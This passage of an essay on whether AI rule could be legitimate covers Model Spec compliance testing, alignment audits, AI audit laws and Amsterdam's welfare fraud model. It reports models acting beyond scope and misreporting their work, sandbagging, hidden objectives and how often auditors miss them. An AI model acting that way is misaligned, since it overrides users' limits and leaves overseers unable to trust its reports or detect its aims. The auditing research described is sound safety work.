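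The graders disagreed as well. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, parents wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. One grader passed the answer because it contained no false statements, while another failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules, which people could also disagree about.

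This limits what any compliance rate can show about the AI's treatment of the shopkeeper. If the model keeps the examination on Saturday, a grader who thinks impartiality requires a common date would pass it, but one who thinks it requires equal burdens would fail it. Someone would have to decide what the principle meant before anyone could measure whether the model had learned it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

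The Model Spec also requires models to act "within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy". This requirement needs little interpretation when a user has set limits, yet a leading model failed to learn it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

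Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also misreported what it had done, so a user who relied on its account might not have known that it had exceeded its limits.

The model had also improved at persisting with difficult tasks. If training rewards a model for finishing, stopping to ask for permission can reduce its reward. Jain acknowledged that the two aims are hard to balance. But this may not be the whole explanation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had gone wrong.

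A model can also recognise a limit and ignore it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulated cyber-attacks, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Even so, clearer wording would not have solved this kind of problem.

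Limits on scope would be especially important for an AI ruler. A parliament that put an AI in charge of school timetables would rely on such a limit to keep it from also rearranging school budgets. OpenAI found the fault in testing before it released the model. But its public test of compliance with the Model Spec covers only text conversations, and the company separately tests models that carry out tasks. Chan also points out that OpenAI's published safety report on an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did not clearly include a test of whether the model paused for approval when it should. People outside the company would have had difficulty checking whether OpenAI's models followed this rule.

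### Discretion that nobody voted for

If citizens' choice of principles gives an AI's decisions any authority, it does so only for decisions that follow those principles. Suppose an AI ruler decided cases for individual households and followed its principles in 87 of every 100. The other 13 households would be living under rules that nobody had chosen, and they usually couldn't tell.

Publishing the principles does not solve this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises transparency about the important rules behind the company's models' behaviour, mainly through the Spec itself. But Chan warns that a developer could respond to public input by changing its rulebook but not its models. The shopkeeper could win her vote, read the new principle on a government website and still find the examination scheduled for a Saturday. Chan wants developers to report how well their models follow each rule,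 but recognises that this could tempt them to make the rules vaguer. A developer can easily claim full compliance with a rule so vague that hardly any behaviour would break it.

Even a model that never broke a clear rule would have to decide what to do when its principles conflicted or did not cover a case. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to settle such cases "alignment discretion". The people or models that compare answers during training exercise this discretion, and they usually record which answer is better but not why. Thousands of these choices might teach a model that impartiality means giving everyone the same examination date, although nobody decided that it should.

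Buyl and colleagues also found that a reward model could closely imitate how people had weighed the principles, but a language model trained with rewards did not necessarily do the same. A developer could therefore recruit a representative panel of citizens to compare answers and still end up with a model that balanced the principles differently than the panel did.

Citizens could take back some of this discretion by voting on difficult cases as well as on principles. A panel could hear the arguments about Saturday examinations, decide what impartiality requires, and have its ruling added to the training examples. This would be worthwhile for common disputes, but it could not cover everything, because an AI that governed schools would face new questions every day.

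### Judges and officials also depart from the law

Human rulers have the same difficulty. Statutes are often vague, judges disagree about what they mean, and officials sometimes ignore them. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that AI models closely resemble judges, because both must extend general rules to cases the lawmakers did not foresee. He also thinks law and AI alignment share the problem of keeping a powerful interpreter faithful to democratic rules. It would be unfair to demand perfect compliance from an AI when nobody expects it from a court. Estlund argues that a properly conducted trial can bind people even when the verdict is wrong. If he is right, an AI would not automatically lose its authority by making mistakes either.

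A trial, however, comes with ways to deal with mistakes. If a human official refused to move the examination, the shopkeeper could appeal, and a court could tell every official how to read the word "impartial" from then on. A court could overturn an AI's decision just as easily, but getting the AI to apply the ruling to later cases would be harder. The developers could add the ruling to the model's instructions or retrain the model, but it might misread the ruling or fail to extend it to new cases, just as it could with the original principle. Officials can misunderstand rulings too, and some resist them, but their superiors can question them and discipline those who refuse to comply.

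OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle disputes its drafters did not foresee. The comparison is reasonable, but OpenAI writes the rules, trains the model that interprets them and decides disputed cases, jobs that a constitutional state divides between separate institutions. If one ministry did all three for an AI ruler, the shopkeeper would have to appeal to the same ministry she was complaining about.

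A model's mistakes can also spread faster and further than an official's. Buyl and colleagues observe that precedents develop gradually, one case at a time, which gives other people a chance to review them. A model's reading of a principle applies everywhere as soon as the model goes into use. Suppose 100 officials each make 200 decisions a year that depend on religious impartiality. If five of them misunderstand the principle, they get up to 1,000 of the 20,000 decisions wrong, and a family can point to a neighbouring town that handles the matter properly. If a single model with the same misunderstanding makes all the decisions, up to 20,000 are wrong, and the family has no town with better decisions to point to.

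The contrast between officials and a model is not always so sharp, since 100 officials from the same religious majority might share a prejudice. A model's consistency also has some advantages. It treats families in the same position alike, and an error that recurs thousands of times leaves a pattern a statistician can find. One successful correction would fix the problem in every town at once, while a court ruling can take years to change what officials do.

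But that advantage depends on knowing that the correction has worked, and retraining can change other decisions too. After each correction, someone independent of the developer would need to test both the old model and the new one on a large set of past and invented cases, including some that involve religions the training examples left out. If the new model still scheduled examinations on holy days, the court could keep the old decisions suspended and order the developers to correct the model again.

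## What auditors can find: a test with a concealed aim, and the new audit laws

The tests that a court would order after correcting an AI ruler are useful only if the model behaves the same way in office as in the tests. A model with a concealed aim might schedule every examination fairly while someone was checking and favour one religion afterwards. To find out how often auditors would notice, researchers have planted such aims in models and asked people who don't know what the aims are to look for them.

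### The 2025 experiment

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the best-known test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to give the answers that a flawed scoring system would rate highly, even when users would not want them, and then trained it not to admit this.

Four teams looked for anything wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three could study its weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. Each team had up to three days. All three teams with full access found the concealed aim, and the fourth did not. The successful teams searched the training data, examined patterns inside the network and tried unusual prompts.

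*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data. But the fourth team had neither the data nor the weights, so its failure alone does not show which it needed more. The teams also had good reason to suspect there was something to find, while the auditor of a real model would not.

### Later tests

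Expert auditors are scarce, and a team cannot repeat a test once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same task to an AI agent with similar tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this test while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

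Auditors did badly against models that hid their abilities. Deliberately underperforming in a test is called sandbagging, and it could make a dangerous system look harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were honest but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team spent up to 160 person-hours on them, and it caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

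This was a hard test because the first team tried to deceive the second, as a dishonest developer might. A model that began sandbagging on its own might have to reason about when to do it, and that reasoning could expose the sandbagging.

The best result comes from an easier test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it. A researcher working with an AI agent picked out all three from a group of five within two hours. The agent alone would have caught only one. It correctly marked the incriminating conversations for the other two, but left them out of its overall report.

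*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation alone, the guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The most effective extra tool, which gave the model many openings of texts to continue, raised this to 58%. Success also depended on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged across all the tools, it ranged from 22% on the hardest type of model to 51% on the easiest. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger one might do better.

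### What each kind of access adds

Questioning a model from outside works well for finding behaviour that appears in ordinary answers, such as flattery, which the AuditBench investigator reliably noticed. It works much less well when the behaviour depends on a condition the auditor has to guess. Some of the models gave researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. An investigator who never claimed to work at Anthropic would have seen nothing unusual. A procurement system that favoured a minister's relatives would be just as hard to catch if auditors tested it only with invented bids from strangers.

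The investigator did much better once it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they were from Anthropic, which suggested what to ask about. On two versions of the model, the investigator succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts. This method requires more control over the model's input than a chat window usually gives, but it doesn't require access to the weights.

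Access to the weights helps auditors less than one might expect. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the investigator's success rate from 40% to 47% on one type of model and made little difference on another. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools slightly lowered the success rate. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to confess to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. But in the sandbagging contest, reading internal activity worked better than reading the models' answers, although the honest models' odd habits caused false alarms.

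Auditors who have the weights can also train the model. In the contest, training on one correct answer from a test restored every sandbagger's full performance on that test. But some honest models improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers often lack the access needed for such training.

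Training data can be the most direct evidence, because a developer who deliberately teaches a model an aim needs material to teach it with. Any auditor can inspect this material for a fully open model such as OLMo 3. The data may reveal less about an aim that arose by accident, for instance because a scoring rule rewarded something slightly different from what the developers wanted.

### Why a clean audit is not proof

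The researchers in all of these tests knew whether the model had a concealed aim, but nobody knows that in a real audit. A clean report may therefore mean that the model is sound or that the auditors missed something. How much it should reassure people depends on how likely the auditors were to find a concealed aim if there was one.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 AI systems have a concealed aim, and that auditors never accuse a sound one. If they catch 58 of the 100, then 942 systems pass, and 42 of those, or 4.5%, still have a concealed aim. The audit has reduced the risk from 10% to 4.5%. Other detection rates give different results:

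| Share of concealed aims that auditors catch | Risk remaining after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

A clean audit is therefore some evidence of alignment, but it may be weak. Nobody knows which row applies to the most advanced models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow behaviours that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Cryptographers have also proved that, in some kinds of model, a developer could plant behaviour that nobody could feasibly detect, even with access to the weights.

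### What current laws and agreements require

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York does. From 1 January 2028, a company that the Illinois Act classes as a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The company chooses the auditor, who must have technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. The company must also let the auditor see unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

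The auditor reports whether the company has complied and makes recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). The company only has to publish a "high-level summary" of the report, within 30 days, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. If the company has broken the law, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, but Wilson Sonsini's comparison with other states indicates that private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

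Much of the audit concerns the company's own safety framework. The Act requires the company to write and publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance, among other things, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor assesses whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act. A company whose model had a concealed aim could therefore pass if it had run the tests it promised and they had found nothing.

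California has so far focused on regulating auditors. CIO Dive reports that in September 2026 the governor signed one law on how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers. An earlier version of the bill defined these as audits required by another state law, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If that definition survived, those other laws will determine what auditors examine, and the register will have little effect until California passes such laws.

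Companies can still choose among the registered auditors, and the auditor gives the report to the company. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general. An early version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final version mentions such a ban only during the audit.

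The European Union lets a public authority examine models itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It does this to check compliance or investigate serious risks, so there is no routine annual audit. The Act does not oblige the Commission to publish its evaluations, and it protects trade secrets. A company that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

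The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is much weaker. Each company agrees to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who checks whether its safety controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company could therefore break its promise by ignoring a bad audit without breaking the law.

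### From trusting the developer to trusting the auditor

Audits can provide evidence of alignment that does not come from the developer, and they can reveal some of the developer's secrets, though usually only to the auditor and not to the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defends this limit on the grounds that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. The defence is weaker for a system that governs people, since citizens have a stronger claim to know how their ruler works than how a product does. Still, publishing every test question in advance would make the tests easier to cheat, so some secrecy would probably remain.

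People who had to trust the developer now have to trust the auditor, which is an improvement only if the auditor is more trustworthy. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed, because the company decides whether to hire it again next year. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while also earning consulting fees from Enron. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a board that inspects and can punish auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also want to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and to require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry.

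Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. The first is the best current practice, and they consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. An AI ruler would seem to need that level, because whoever ran it would have so much to gain from deceiving the auditors. It would also need frequent audits, since developers keep changing their systems and an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

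In Anthropic's tests, agents built on Claude audited versions of Claude. If an AI ruler and its auditor also came from the same family of models, they might share a flaw that neither would report.

### Whether citizens have a reason to accept an audit

Most people can judge some audit findings for themselves, such as how often a system wrongly flags members of each group, which Amsterdam examined for its welfare fraud model. But few citizens could tell from a full report on a search for concealed aims whether the auditors had done it well. So it may seem that the audit gives them no reason to believe anything, and that they must simply trust a different group of strangers.

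People rely on experts they cannot judge all the time, though, and often with good reason. An airline passenger who cannot inspect a wing still knows that an inspector who passed a cracked one could lose their licence, that other engineers can check the work, and that crashes are hard to hide. She is judging how the experts are held to account, which takes no knowledge of engineering.

Citizens could judge an AI ruler's auditors in the same way. They can understand whether the prime minister appointed the auditors, whether a second team with the same access agreed with them, and what happened to the last auditor who missed something. By these standards, the accord would be far from adequate. The Illinois law would be better, but it would still let the company choose its auditor. The European Commission comes closest to meeting them because it does not depend on the developer for its income,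 but it would be badly placed to audit an AI ruler run by the European Union.

The comparison with aircraft fails in one respect. Planes make millions of flights, so inspectors build up a record that everyone can see. A concealed aim might go unnoticed for years, so a long series of clean audits could mean either that the auditors were good or that they were easy to fool. As a partial solution, an independent body could regularly mix models with planted aims in among those that auditors examine, and publish how many the auditors caught. Anyone could understand a result such as "nine out of ten", and it would be a rough guide to how far to trust a clean audit, although real concealed aims might be harder to find than planted ones.

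Citizens would also have to obey the AI ruler even if they distrusted its auditors, whereas a passenger who distrusts the inspectors can take the train. This matters because Estlund requires authority to be acceptable to every qualified point of view. If auditors missed two concealed aims in five, a reasonable citizen could doubt that the ruler was aligned, however many audits it had passed. That doubt would be much harder to defend if the auditors caught nearly all of them and answered to someone other than the ruler and its developer.

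## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: built, audited and debated in public

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. It was much simpler than a language model, and it did not rule anyone, because officials made all the decisions. City staff built it, published a description of how it worked, tested it for bias, consulted welfare recipients' representatives and abandoned it after a live pilot. Although the city had combined public ownership, openness and auditing, people still objected on record, for different reasons.

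### Why the city wanted a model

Until 2007 Amsterdam sent officials to the home of everyone who applied for welfare. Caseworkers now read each application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants and visit them unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

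Officials also knew that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) concluded from Dutch experience that it is virtually impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination. Amsterdam thought it could do better by taking more care.

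### How Smart Check scored an application

The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnicity. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates how much each characteristic adds to a risk score, so staff could see why a score was high. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

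A flag led officials to review an application but did not itself stop anyone's benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one official checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt adds in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (2025) that the first official used a six-question checklist. The application form told people about the model and let them opt out, but nobody did. This is weak evidence of consent, since someone asking for welfare may worry that opting out will look suspicious.

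The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, whose laboratory at the University of Amsterdam advised the city, warned that a model trained this way could inherit the investigators' biases. If the investigators had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to treat that group as more likely to commit fraud.

### What the reviewers and the recipients thought

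The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission (of which Çapkurt is vice-chair) and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights.

In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, and they met with it twice more. In response to its criticism, they used fewer characteristics and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. One member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters, "We distrusted it from the start."

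The city went ahead anyway. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, published on the city's research website, Open Research Amsterdam, later credited the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm" but left out the Participation Council's request to stop. The Participation Council no longer exists. The city council repealed the ordinance behind it, on a proposal dated 12 December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The repeal may have had nothing to do with Smart Check, but it shows how little power an advisory body has over the government it advises.

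### The first model and the correction

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications, and officials rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men. The city then tested its caseworkers too, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This gave the model less reason to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares wrongful flags before and after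 the correction and in the pilot:

| Comparison | First model | After correction | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch 30% more likely than Dutch | About equal | Dutch more likely |
| Western or non-Western nationality | Non-Western almost twice as likely | About equal | No figure given |
| Gender | Men 14% more likely | Little change | Women 22% more likely |

Whether the results for the two groups were "about equal" depends on the measure. The city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants. The gap was much wider among applicants who had done nothing wrong, of whom it flagged 25.9% of the Dutch and 43.9% of the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged,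 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch had been flagged wrongly, so Dutch applicants fared worse on this measure.

No correction could have removed all these gaps. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch had nothing wrong with their applications. If the correction had made the city's chosen measure exactly 15% for both groups, the model would have wrongly flagged about 28% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of the blameless non-Dutch ones. Bias may have caused part of the difference between 53% and 40%, since the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was subjective.

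### How a correction moves wrongful flags to someone else

The correction also disadvantaged people whom the developers were not thinking about. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people submit applications with nothing wrong in them. The first version of a model relies heavily on how often people have moved house, which counts against non-Dutch applicants. The corrected version relies less on addresses and more on previous benefits, which in this example are more common among parents. Both versions wrongly flag 150 people, but more of those flagged by the corrected version are parents.

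| Group | Applicants | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, no children | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Dutch parents | 100 | 10 | 35 |
| Non-Dutch, no children | 400 | 80 | 40 |
| Non-Dutch parents | 100 | 20 | 35 |

Before the correction, the model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch applicants and 20% of non-Dutch ones. Afterwards it wrongly flags 15% of each, so a test based only on nationality shows no disparity. But the rate for parents rises from 15% to 35%, and non-Dutch parents, whom the correction was partly meant to help, are wrongly flagged more often than before.

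This happens because the correction doesn't make the model more accurate. If the model makes as many mistakes as before, sparing one person means flagging another. A more accurate model could help one group without hurting another. So could one that flagged fewer people, though it would miss more of the errors it is meant to find. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the correction widened the gap.

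Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who informally advised the city, had warned officials about this kind of problem, arguing that even if the model became fair to migrants overall, it could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. An auditor can always divide people into smaller groups, and the smallest contain too few people for a reliable test.

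### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check on real applications. The model was meant to reduce investigations but increased them. It flagged 408 of 1,582 applications, or about 26%, according to the totals Çapkurt gives from the city's evaluation. The old process had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, according to Lighthouse Reports.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation and far fewer real applications did. The city could easily have raised it, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. More generally,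 earlier tests may not have been enough because people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred, according to the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*.

There is also disagreement about whether the model worked well. According to Çapkurt, the city's evaluation found that Smart Check selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports found hardly any improvement in the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation.

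Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found a pilot that showed enormous bias "very difficult to justify". His official reason was that the city could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt replies that nobody ever can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable.

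The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's tests had found that they were biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked the reporters why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than officials. The question is fair, and the comparison with the caseworkers is one of the project's most useful results. But the caseworkers' uncorrected bias is a reason to correct them, and it doesn't make a biased model acceptable.

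### Objections that openness and testing answered

City employees built the model and an alderman could stop it, so the objection that a private company had chosen its aims did not apply. The objection that the model was secret was also weak, because the city published a description of the data it used and gave the reporters several versions of the model. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier case of this.

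That arrangement requires trust, because the city could have sent false figures. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Smart Check's scores could also be explained far better than a language model's outputs can. An official could see that an applicant's previous benefits had raised her score. But raising her score for that reason is like fining a driver for the kind of car she owns. The applicant would know why the model had flagged her and could still say that she had done nothing to deserve it.

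### Objections that testing confirmed

Van der Vliet said the Participation Council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. The pilot confirmed that concern, as well as de Zwart's warning that the correction would not settle the matter. The complaint about proportionality also became stronger once the model was flagging a quarter of applicants.

The pilot also undermined the city's own claims about the model. The advantages listed in the city's register entry include that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains both claims. It also contains a note that the model is out of use, but not the reason the city dropped it.

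All of these objections depend on factual claims about Smart Check, so a better model could have resolved them. De Koning's request for more time was a reasonable reply to them, but it did not address people who did not want the city to build any such model.

### Objections that no version of the model would have met

De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, which nobody can really predict. Greater accuracy would not have satisfied him, because even a model that was right about 95% of the people it flagged would have singled them out for resembling others.

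Welfare recipients' advocates objected to treating recipients as suspects at all. They wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and the distrust recipients felt from officials. When the reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she said that the Participation Council had always complained of it. No redesign of Smart Check could have met the objection to being treated as a suspect, but it applies equally to human investigators, so it is not an objection to AI authority as such. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. Such a tool would use much of the same technology without treating anyone as a suspect.

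Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained instead that officials had worked on the model for years but told the council about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. She thought questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified should be settled through politics. Officials had already decided what counts as bias when they chose which wrongful flags to equalise. A debate and a vote before the project began would have largely met her objection, which no bias test could do.

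### What the case can show about AI rule

Smart Check was a narrow scoring tool, and Çapkurt thinks it probably fell outside the European ban on decisions based solely on profiling, because officials had room to disagree with it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI that decided who received welfare, let alone one that wrote the welfare laws. It also doesn't show how common the objections were, because the Participation Council spoke for about 35,000 recipients, whose individual opinions might have been more varied. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* provides some wider evidence from a study of how benefit recipients see AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of the AI.

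The case is better evidence about the remedies. Openness and testing gave critics the facts they needed to show that the model was unfair, but the decision to stop using it depended on an elected city council and an alderman who feared the council's criticism. Stopping was also easy because the city still had caseworkers to take the work back, which it would not have if an AI ruler had replaced them.

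## Public Constitutional AI: would writing an AI's principles make its rule self-government?

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city about its fraud model but could not stop it. In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) proposes giving the public binding power over AI. A country's citizens would write a constitution for AI, and developers would have to train every powerful model used there on it.

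When people claim the right to rule because they know better, Estlund asks what makes them boss. If writing an AI's principles made its rule a form of self-government, the AI might not need to answer this question, because it would only carry out those principles and the citizens would still be the boss.

### What a company's constitution cannot supply

Abiri thinks AI authority has two deficits, the first of which is opacity. A published constitution like Anthropic's lets anyone read and criticise a system's general rules, but it does little to explain individual decisions.

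Abiri calls the second the "political community deficit". He argues that a judge's rulings have authority partly because the judge belongs to the community that lives under them. The judge relies on understandings that its members share, and they can argue back. An AI system, he argues, belongs to no community. His example is Delphi, a research system trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from people in the United States. Its answer to "Can I kill a tyrant?" was that this was wrong, but its answer changed to okay when "Tyrant" had a capital T. A current model would probably not make that mistake, but better accuracy would not answer Abiri's main objection, which is that such a system calculates from past judgements and cannot take part in the arguments through which a community revises them.

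A company cannot fix this deficit by drafting its principles more carefully, because it still chooses them itself and usually writes them for humanity as a whole, which has no parliament or courts to adopt them. Abiri thinks public ownership would not be enough either, since a public body that built its own AI would face much the same problem. He wants the public to help decide how developers train the AI.

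### How citizens would write the principles

Abiri borrows his procedure from scholars of constitution-making, who call it an hourglass because many people take part at the start, few in the middle and many again at the end. The government first teaches people about AI, then collects their proposals and worries through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives drafts the text, mostly out of public view so that its members can bargain candidly. The public then ratifies the draft in a referendum or through an elected body.

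Ratification would give citizens a veto, which Anthropic's participants never had. But a single vote on a whole document would have the same weakness as the Swiss survey about the Apertus Charter, because voters could not choose between rival versions of a clause and would see only the one the drafters picked.

Abiri would also create "AI courts". Anyone who thought an AI system had violated the constitution could sue, and the court would add its ruling to a public collection of cases. Suppose a lending system refused qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. A ruling against it would make the principle of fairness more specific, and developers would train later models on both the ruling and the constitution. A model could also cite the cases closest to its decision, so the person affected could argue that her case was different.

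These courts would be slow to change an AI's behaviour. Abiri accepts that developers cannot keep retraining models already in use, so the rulings would mainly shape new ones. A borrower might win her case, and the system might still treat other borrowers as it had treated her until it was replaced.

Abiri presents the scheme as a thought experiment, which assumes that training a model on a constitution works as developers claim. Tests of models against their developers' rulebooks suggest that it works only in part. He also leaves open whether American law would allow the scheme, since courts might treat compulsory training on an official text as compelled speech. Small countries might struggle to adopt it, because global companies could decide that their markets were not worth a separate model.

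### Recognition as the aim

In his 2026 article, Abiri's aim is for the public to recognize the power behind an AI system as rightful. He treats a public constitution as one option among several and gives three principles for achieving this recognition.

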